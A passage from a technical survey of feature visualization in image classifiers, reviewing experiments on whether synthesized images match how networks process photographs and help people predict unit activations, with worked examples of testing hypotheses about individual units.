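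The rival explanation is that the probability is hard to optimize. The gradient of the probability sᵢ is sᵢ times the gradient of log sᵢ. When 1,000 classes have equal activations, sᵢ is 0.001, so a search that maximizes the probability starts with a very small gradient. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent objective that avoids this problem and found it no better, which suggests that small gradients weren't the main cause. They also report that a strong learned image model fixes the problem, whatever its cause, and that maximizing probabilities is then principled. Plug and Play Generative Networks take this approach by combining the log-softmax with a generator.

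The softmax makes less sense for hidden units than for class outputs. A photograph in ImageNet has one correct label, so one class output should be high and the rest low, but a unit for fur and a unit for eyes should both respond to a dog. A search that lowers the activation of every other unit in the layer could remove features that normally appear with fur. It may be safer to maximize the raw activation and then report which other units the picture activates.

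For class outputs, researchers have measured selectivity in all three families by counting how many images the classifier assigned to the intended class. Görgün and colleagues did this for pixel search, Carnemolla and colleagues for optimized prompts, and Alcorn and colleagues for rendered poses.

### The route through the network

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2023) tested whether synthesized images and photographs activate the same lower-layer units. A photograph of a cat activates the "cat" output partly because units for features such as paws respond to it. They argue that if a synthesized cat explains that output well, it should activate many of the same units.

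They used pictures made with the method from *Feature Visualization* for the last-layer units of Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet. Each of these units stands for a known class, so there is no doubt about what it ought to respond to. At each layer, they compared the activations for three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class, two photographs of different classes, and a photograph with a synthesized picture of the same class. Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation r, which is high when the activations that are largest for one image are also largest for the other. They then rescaled the result:

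similarity = (r for photograph and picture − r for different classes) / (r for same class − r for different classes)

The similarity is 1 if the picture resembles a photograph of its class as closely as another photograph of that class does, and 0 if it resembles one no more closely than an unrelated photograph does. If the three correlations were 0.45, 0.40 and 0.60, for example, the similarity would be (0.45 − 0.40)/(0.60 − 0.40) = 0.25.

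The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In many of those layers, cat photographs were about as similar to synthesized cats as to photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same results.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a picture may differ from photographs in low-level features such as texture, but they expect the network to process the two similarly in its middle layers, which respond to parts of objects. They consider passing their check necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method.

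Such similarity may not be necessary either. A pencil sketch of a cat would probably activate very different units from a photograph in many layers, yet it would still help a person recognize cats. The low similarity is good evidence that these pictures are a poor guide to the intermediate steps by which the network recognizes a photograph, but weaker evidence that they misrepresent what the output responds to. That is easier to judge by testing predictions about new images.

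The check also covers only one network and one pixel-wise method. Later pixel-wise methods might do better, and VITAL should, partly because it is designed to match activations in several layers.

In a separate experiment, Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualizations show unrelated pictures, while its accuracy on photographs hardly changes. They conclude that an outside auditor, such as a regulator, can't rely on feature visualizations of a network someone else trained. Using top-activating photographs instead doesn't fully solve this, because earlier work they cite shows that people can manipulate those too.

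### What the extremes leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a result about how much anyone could learn from a unit's extremes, even with a perfect search. They treat the unit as a function f that maps an image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, to an activation between 0 and 1. The visualization supplies the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations. A person can then use any rule to predict f(x) for a new image x.

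A guess halfway between the lowest and highest values is never wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every rule and every unit, some other unit has the same visualization, and the rule's largest error on one of the two is at least half the range. By a further theorem, nobody can reliably tell even whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Both results hold even if the person knows that f is a neural network trained to minimize its error on data.

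The problem already arises with two pixels and two very simple units:

f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The functions f and g both reach their maximum of 1 when the two pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when the two pixels are black, so their visualizations are identical. But when only the first pixel is white, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

A person can predict the unit's activation accurately only under strong assumptions, such as that the unit is constant, or that it is linear and has a single input. If the activation is known to change slowly enough from one image to the next, a person can at least tell which extreme a new image is closer to.

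How much this matters in practice depends on the theorem's other assumptions. The theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every unit of a given kind, and trained networks may contain few of the difficult ones. Error is defined as the largest error on any image, including static that no camera would record. The theorem also assumes that the person sees one image at each extreme, whereas people often look at several pictures along with photographs. For linear units, the result also depends on which images are allowed. If all images must have the same length, as in the procedure of Erhan and colleagues, the image that activates the unit most is the unit's filter, and together with the two extreme values it determines the unit completely.

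Restricting the search to images from a generator or a renderer doesn't avoid the general problem, because finding the image that activates the unit most still doesn't determine how the unit responds to the others. So the theorem rules out a guarantee that a picture will predict how a unit behaves in an unfamiliar network. Pictures may still be useful for the networks people actually train, but it takes experiments to find out.

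### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such experiment on hidden units. In each trial, the participant saw nine images that strongly activate one channel of Inception-V1 and nine that activate it as little as possible. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and the participant had to pick the one that activates the channel strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

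The reference images were either synthetic, made with the method from *Feature Visualization*, or photographs from ImageNet. The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline. Participants were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than chance.

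In a second experiment with the same set-up, 23 people scored 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Photographs therefore clearly helped more, although the size of their advantage is uncertain. Experts did no better than lay people. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, scores fell to 64% with synthetic images and 73% with photographs. Some participants called the synthetic images exhausting to understand.

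One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the questions also use photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images. That is reasonable, but a narrower objection remains. If a unit responds to feathers, its top photographs mostly show birds, and so does the correct answer. A participant can match bird to bird without knowing whether the unit responds to the feathers, the beak or the sky.

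### Covering part of a photograph

A follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), removed this shortcut by having people choose between two copies of the same photograph, each partly covered by a square. In one copy the square was placed where it lowered the unit's activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Both copies show the same bird, so the participant has to know which part of it matters to the unit. Fel and colleagues later used this task for MACO.

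This is where synthetic images ought to have an advantage, since their defenders say that they isolate the cause of the activation. Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mix of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

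All the visualizations helped a little, and none was clearly better than another. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Simple rules that don't depend on the unit came close to people's scores. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives about 63%, as does always choosing the copy whose square hides the area with less contrast.

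The task is limited because a large square covers several features at once, and the two squares sometimes changed the activation by similar amounts. People did better when the difference between the two effects was larger. Still, the experiment does not support the claim that synthetic images show causes better than photographs do.

The later covered-photograph studies of MACO and VITAL compare synthetic methods only with each other or with no images, so their reported results don't show whether the newer pictures help people predict a unit's behavior better than photographs do. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people in the MACO study found the vision transformer significantly harder to predict than the two convolutional networks.

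### Nine networks and harder questions

Inception-V1 is old, and researchers had developed the synthetic method on it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph task on nine networks. They tested 84 randomly chosen units in each, and about 76,000 responses passed their quality checks.

With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network. They scored lower with synthetic images in every network where the study tried them. The study didn't try them on vision transformers, because the standard method gave incoherent pictures and the known fix seemed hard to justify. Synthetic images worked significantly better on a ResNet-50 trained to resist altered images than on an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still far more helpful.

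Poor settings might explain why the synthetic images were less helpful than photographs, since the best settings differed between networks and sometimes between units in the same layer. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tuned the settings separately for each unit. They made the pictures as varied as possible while requiring them to activate the unit at least as strongly as the best photographs did. People still found these pictures less helpful than photographs.

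The researchers then made the question harder for two of the networks by using less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. These still activate the unit more strongly than all but about 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs. Scores dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images.

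This could be unfair if the less extreme photographs belong to a different facet from the references. Zimmermann and colleagues think they don't, because the distribution of each unit's activations had a single smooth hump instead of separate peaks. That isn't conclusive, since human faces and lion faces could activate a unit over the same range. Either way, people who had seen the images that activated a unit most strongly knew little about how it responded to images that activated it slightly less.

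### Studies from 2026

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the unit's range, which give almost no information about what it prefers. Participants' accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but they scored 60.0% on a ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer because they could still use the weakly activating references to rule out an answer.

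Earlier scores on this task therefore overstate how well people understood the units, and by different amounts for different networks. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on the ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer, but the transformer's score is higher relative to these new baselines. The control used only photographs, so it doesn't show how much elimination helped people who saw synthetic images. Elimination doesn't affect the covered-photograph task, which has no weakly activating references.

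Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two open tasks. Participants saw a MACO image of a sparse-autoencoder feature, nine top photographs and heat maps of where the feature responds. They then either clicked on a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond, or described the feature in words. The study covered six vision transformers and about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

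Clicking directly tests prediction. On a scale where a spot with average activation scores 50, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, to 86 for a transformer of similar size trained on labelled photographs. People can thus predict a good deal about these features. But everyone saw the MACO image and the photographs together, so the MACO image's own contribution is unknown.

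Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score and the least agreement between descriptions. This is a reason to be cautious about studies in which people judge how clear a set of pictures looks, such as the comparison on DINOv3 by Zhou and colleagues.

Automated tests could check far more units. According to Colin and colleagues, Zimmermann's group later replaced the participants in the two-photograph task with a measure of how similar two images look to people, and its scores correlate with the human ones. Such a measure is based on visual resemblance, so it probably shares the weakness of matching bird to bird.

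Some current work uses no synthetic images. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) pairs an automated pipeline for explaining sparse-autoencoder features with a small user study. Participants received five top photographs per feature, marked with activation scores. The study covered two features, one for bare branches and one for water, because even those took participants 25 minutes on average.

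### The case for synthetic images

Defenders of synthesis can accept most of these numbers but dispute what they measure. They mainly argue that optimization can show what drives a unit when a dataset can't. A synthetic image may reveal that a unit responds to something ImageNet lacks, but every question in the two-photograph experiments came from ImageNet, so knowing this wouldn't help a participant answer them.

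For the feather unit, a fairer test would have people predict whether it responds more to a feathered hat or a plucked chicken. Someone who had seen only photographs of birds might well choose the chicken, while someone who had seen a synthetic image of feathers alone would choose the hat. None of these experiments included such a question. The covered photographs come closest, since they separate parts that usually occur together, and the synthetic images had no advantage in that test.

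Defenders also point out that they never recommended using synthetic images alone. Olah and colleagues checked their guess about the dog-fur unit against photographs. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always together with other methods.

In the 2021 experiment, participants did no better with a mix of five photographs and four synthetic images than with nine photographs. That counts against showing people both at once. The result is less informative about a researcher who spends an hour on one unit, makes new pictures to test each guess and measures the activations, because participants answered in under ten seconds on average and couldn't run tests of their own.

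### Where the evidence is missing

The evidence is uneven across the three families:

| Test | Pixel-wise | Generator | Renderer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Tested against top photographs | Tested against top photographs and pixel-wise images | Tested against diffusion-guided images |
| Selectivity | Tested on class outputs | Tested on class outputs | Tested on class outputs |
| Processing | Fourier images failed in most layers of Inception-V1 | Not part of the study by Geirhos and colleagues | Not part of that study |
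| Prediction by people | Fourier images did worse than photographs or no better; MACO and VITAL beat the Fourier method | Raters described and scored images but predicted nothing | No participants; a regression predicted classifier scores from scene settings |

None of the prediction experiments showed people images from a generator or a renderer. More realistic pictures might help, since participants seem to find familiar-looking images easier to use. But a generator that draws grass under every lawn mower could lead people to cover the wrong part of the photograph. The covered-photograph task could show which effect is larger, as long as one group saw the top photographs and another saw no images.

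## Which questions about a network each approach can answer

A picture can give a researcher an idea to test even when it doesn't let people predict what a unit will do next. Nguyen and colleagues used DGN-AM this way on a video classifier, a captioning network, and a classifier in which they had planted a colour fault.

### From a picture to an experiment

The video classifier LRCN sorts videos into 101 human activities. A convolutional part extracts features from each frame, and a recurrent part combines them and could in principle use the order of the frames. For each output, Nguyen and colleagues synthesized a 160-frame video, the same length as the training videos. The videos looked sensible, but the frames didn't follow on from one another. For basketball, they looked like unrelated moments from a game. This suggested that LRCN doesn't use the order of the frames.

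The jumps alone didn't prove that LRCN doesn't rely on frame order, because the search might have missed smooth videos that activate the output more. So they shuffled the frames of real videos, and LRCN's classifications stayed largely the same. They give no accuracy figures for this test. The test also doesn't show whether LRCN could use frame order if a task required it, since one frame of a basketball game is probably enough to identify the activity.

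A related version of LRCN writes captions. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe searching for images that would make it produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". From different random starts, they got only branches and trees. The generator can draw birds, as its pictures for "brambling" show, so its limits don't explain why the birds were missing. They then used Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The network had captioned the original correctly, and its caption for the edited version still mentioned a bird.

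Unedited photographs of birds on branches could not have revealed this error, because the caption is correct for them. The edit shows that the bird wasn't necessary for the caption, at least in that photograph, but it doesn't show which part of the network is at fault. The image part may confuse branches with birds, or the language part may have learned that sentences about branches usually mention birds. Nguyen and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

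Nguyen and colleagues' channel-swapping test imitated a bug that reorders the colour channels of every image from red-green-blue to blue-red-green before the network receives it. A red strawberry then looks green, a green leaf blue and a blue sky red. If this happens in both training and testing, accuracy may hardly change, so the bug is easy to miss. In the test, DGN-AM's pictures had the same wrong colours as the training photographs.

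This would expose a real bug only if the search varied the image that the network itself receives. If it varied the image before the faulty conversion, the conversion would swap the colours and the pictures would look normal. Once the search had revealed a possible bug, displaying the network's input for one ordinary photograph would confirm it.

For the video classifier and the captioner, the pictures suggested a hypothesis, and an experiment on real inputs settled it. The colour example shows only that the method can reveal a known fault.

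### Choosing a search for the question

The table lists five common questions, with the family that is usually the best place to start.

| Question | Start with | What would count as an answer | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which local pattern raises the activation? | Pixel-wise | The same pattern from different starts and under different constraints | Draw the pattern alone; remove it from photographs |
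| Do inputs unlike any photograph also raise it? | Pixel-wise | One such image with a high activation | Compare with the best photographs; change the image slightly and measure again |
| Which natural object or scene goes with it? | Generator | The same object from two different generators | New photographs of the object, of similar objects and of the usual setting without the object |
| Does it tolerate changes of viewpoint or light? | Renderer | A curve of activation against angle | Repeat with other objects and with photographs |
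| Does it separate shape from texture? | Renderer that can change both | Activations for each shape with each texture | Photographs of unusual combinations |

### Local patterns

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues that optimization establishes a causal link, because everything in the resulting image is there to make the unit respond more. This is nearly true of a pixel search with weak constraints, but not of a generator, which in the two-pixel example brightened a pixel even though doing so lowered the activation.

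*Curve detectors* is a detailed study of a family of neurons in Inception-V1, particularly 3b:379. Every pixel search on these neurons produced curves, even with a term that rewards differences between images. The researchers then drew their own curves with different orientations and curvatures. Some of these drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Angles made of two straight lines activated the neurons less, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner.

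The synthesized pictures also had bright, opposite colours on the two sides of the curve and short lines at right angles to it. But the drawings showed that the neurons respond to curves largely regardless of colour. A picture made to maximize activation can show weak preferences as prominently as strong ones, so researchers need separate drawings to find out which parts matter most.

Comparisons between units should use the same settings for each unit. Bladon and Bent used one set of settings for seven regions in their model of the brain. The patterns became larger and more complex from V1 to V4, consistent with the known order of these areas.

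### Inputs unlike any photograph

One example is enough to answer yes to this question. The exaggerated faces that Bladon and Bent synthesized are a good example for their model, but they don't show that a real brain would respond the same way.

A pixel search is the natural choice for testing whether a unit responds to images unlike photographs, because a generator's training steers it away from such images. A renderer falls between the two. It can turn a school bus upside down, which few photographs show, but every image still contains a bus.

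A high activation on a strange image may depend on a detail that nobody can see. In *Curve detectors*, barely visible changes to a drawn curve sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations. If the activation drops sharply when the image shifts by one pixel, the strange image shows that the unit is fragile but gives little evidence of what kinds of pattern it responds to.

### Objects and scenes

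Generators are good at suggesting natural objects that a unit may respond to. Earlier researchers had studied hidden units in an AlexNet trained on scenes. They slid a patch across photographs, recorded where the activation fell, and asked people to label the regions that mattered. DGN-AM's pictures generally matched these labels. For a unit labelled as a TV screen detector, the pictures also showed people on TV. One could test whether the unit responds to the screen, the person or both by measuring its activation on photographs of a blank screen, a person on a screen and a person without a screen.

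Closely related objects are harder to tell apart. Nguyen and colleagues could see in the synthesized pictures that the bullfrog had darker, rougher skin than the tree frog, but they could hardly distinguish the Indian elephant from the African one, even in photographs. A synthesized picture of an elephant therefore doesn't show which species the output stands for, but the output's activations on photographs of both species might.

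The type of generator also matters. Zhou and colleagues report that searching over prompts loses little information for class outputs, because class labels correspond to words, but loses much more for hidden units.

An object can also accompany a unit's activation without being what the unit detects. Many of the photographs that activate neuron 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so it is reasonable to say that clocks are the object associated with this neuron in the dataset, even though they are not the pattern that raises its activation.

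### Viewpoint and light

Rotating a photograph within the image plane doesn't require a 3D model. *Curve detectors* rotated photographs that activated one curve neuron, and its response gradually faded as the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. Turning a dog's head from the front to the side does require a 3D model, because a photograph of the front doesn't show the side.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe a unit that they believe detects dog heads in any pose. Its synthesized picture shows a head with impossible geometry. This could mean that the unit responds to any single view, or that it needs features from several views at once. They point out that a 3D model can supply images of a dog's head from different angles, each showing only one view, which would help distinguish the two explanations. The pose and lighting sweeps of unit 521 provided this kind of evidence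 for a model neuron.

### Shape and texture

To separate shape from texture, one has to vary both. In the following invented example, the numbers are a unit's activations on four renders:

| | Fur | Smooth plastic |
|---|---|---|
| Dog shape | 9 | 3 |
| Ball | 7 | 1 |

Fur adds 6 to the activation on either shape, and the dog shape adds 2 with either texture. The unit responds to both, but mostly to fur. If the furry ball's activation were only 2, fur would add 6 on a dog but only 1 on a ball, so the unit would respond mainly to the combination. Testing only the furry dog and the smooth dog couldn't distinguish these two cases.

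The renderer studies so far have not run this test on single units. Elumalai and colleagues left out texture, and Beilharz and Wallis varied shape and material only in separate experiments. But Galella and colleagues mention an earlier set of rendered images, PUG:ImageNet, that varies texture along with background, size, orientation and lighting for objects from 151 classes. Someone could measure a unit's activation on those images but couldn't use the set to search over new scenes.

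### When the search finds nothing

If no picture for a unit contains a face, it is tempting to conclude that the unit ignores faces. The following inequality shows why this doesn't follow:

highest activation found ≤ highest activation the method can reach ≤ highest activation over all images

A successful search therefore shows that the unit can respond at least this strongly. An unsuccessful search doesn't set an upper limit on the response, because either inequality may be strict.

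The first gap is that the search can miss a good image it could have reached. Tausani and colleagues ran their invariance search on 50 hidden units in each of two layers of ResNet-50. In the deeper layer, 27.4% of runs converged in a normally trained network, compared with 89.4% in a version trained to resist altered images. Someone comparing the resulting pictures could mistake unfinished searches for a difference between the networks.

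The second gap arises when a method can't produce the relevant image. DGN-AM draws faces poorly, so the absence of faces in its pictures is weak evidence that a unit doesn't respond to faces. A renderer can have the same problem for a simpler reason. In *MAPS*, the camera couldn't get close enough to the bullet train.

If someone has a photograph that activates the unit strongly, they can find out which gap is responsible:

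1. Use the generator or renderer to reproduce the photograph as closely as possible, ignoring the unit.
2. Measure the unit's activation on the copy.
3. If it is high, the method can produce a suitable image, and the original search failed to find it.
4. If it is low, the method probably can't reproduce whatever the unit responds to.

Suppose the photograph reaches 12 and the search found nothing above 5. If a copy of the photograph reaches 11, the search probably missed a stronger image that was in the reachable set. If the copy reaches only 4, the reachable set probably contains no such image. Making the copy (step 1) is also a search and can fail, but it is usually easier because the target is known. Elumalai and colleagues made a similar check on their renderer by turning a sphere into the Stanford Bunny, a standard 3D test model.

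Without such a photograph, an unsuccessful search is only as informative as the method is reliable. Suppose it seems 50% likely that a unit responds to faces. If the method finds faces for 80% of the units that respond to them, and for none that don't, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability to 17%. With a 30% success rate, the probability falls only to 41%. One could estimate the success rate by testing the method on constructed units, such as the one that combines "goldfish" and "school bus".

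### What the pictures leave out

None of the three families shows how often a unit's preferred pattern occurs in real data. Measuring that requires running the unit on a dataset. For example, neuron 3b:379 is active in only 11% of cases, and strong activations are much rarer than weak ones.

Images that maximize a unit's activation also don't show what moderate activations mean. *Curve detectors* examined random images from the whole range of a neuron's activations. Weak activations tended to come from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. When the neuron was close to becoming active, the images mostly showed straight lines or had no arcs. Curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation suppressed the neuron most strongly.

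To test this impression, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. The images that activated the neuron strongly reliably showed curves, but most activations are weak, and many of the images that produced weak ones didn't seem to contain a curve. The researchers therefore weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency. For example, if a neuron outputs 10 in 10% of cases and 500 in 1%, the weak activations add 1 to its average output and the strong ones add 5. Measured this way, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of 3b:379's output.

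The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. Labelling errors are plausible, because when they visualized which lower-layer neurons had caused the response, they found subtle curves in many images labelled as having none. But the neuron may still have a weaker second role that the synthesized pictures don't show.

A picture of what activates a hidden unit doesn't show whether the unit affects the network's output. One way to find out, described in *Zoom In*, is to follow the unit's connections to later layers. The curve neurons feed into units for circles, spirals and 3D curvature, as one would expect. A more direct way is to intervene, as *SALVE* did when it suppressed the "church" feature. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes earlier work that set neurons to zero to measure their importance for the network's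 performance. Even this can underestimate a unit's importance if other units carry the same information and make up for its loss.

### One unit, three searches

The unit and activations in the following example are invented to illustrate how the three approaches could work together. The photographs that most activate a unit in a middle layer of a classifier all show Dalmatians on lawns, and the highest activation is 10. The unit could be responding to the dogs, the spots or the grass.

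1. A pixel search from several starts produces round, dark spots on a pale background and reaches 18. There is no dog and no grass, so the spots are now the main hypothesis.
2. One generator produces a Dalmatian on a lawn, which reaches 11, and another produces a spotted mug, which reaches 10. Spots can therefore activate the unit on quite different objects, and the grass doesn't seem necessary.
3. A renderer puts spotted and plain textures on a dog and a ball against a grey background. The spotted dog reaches 9, the spotted ball 8, the plain dog 2 and the plain ball 1. Turning the objects changes little, but the activation falls to 2 when the camera moves so far back that the spots blur together.
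4. The researcher writes down predictions for new photographs before measuring them. Dice and dominoes with dark spots should activate the unit, and a white poodle on a lawn should not.
5. If the predictions hold, a large set of photographs shows how often the unit is active and what its moderate activations look like. Setting the unit to zero shows whether the "Dalmatian" output depends on it.

The spots appear in the pictures from the pixel search and both generators. These methods have different limits, so the spots are unlikely to be an artifact of one method. The researcher used the renderer to test a spotted texture chosen because of the earlier pictures, so that result supports the spots but isn't an independent discovery of them. None of these results rules out a second facet.

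If the generators had instead drawn only plain dogs, with activations of about 3, they might be unable to draw the right kind of spots. The researcher could check this by having them reproduce one of the Dalmatian photographs. If the pixel search had reached an activation of 18 with coloured static and the generators had still drawn spots, both results could be correct. The unit would respond to both static and spots, and the spots would better predict its response to photographs.

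A third possibility is that the rendered Dalmatian reaches only 2, although photographs of Dalmatians reach 10. Either the render lacks something that the unit responds to, such as the lawn, or the unit reacts differently to computer graphics. The researcher could cut a Dalmatian out of a photograph and place it on the renderer's grey background. If the activation stays near 10, the problem is how the renderer draws the dog. If it drops to 2, the lawn probably mattered.
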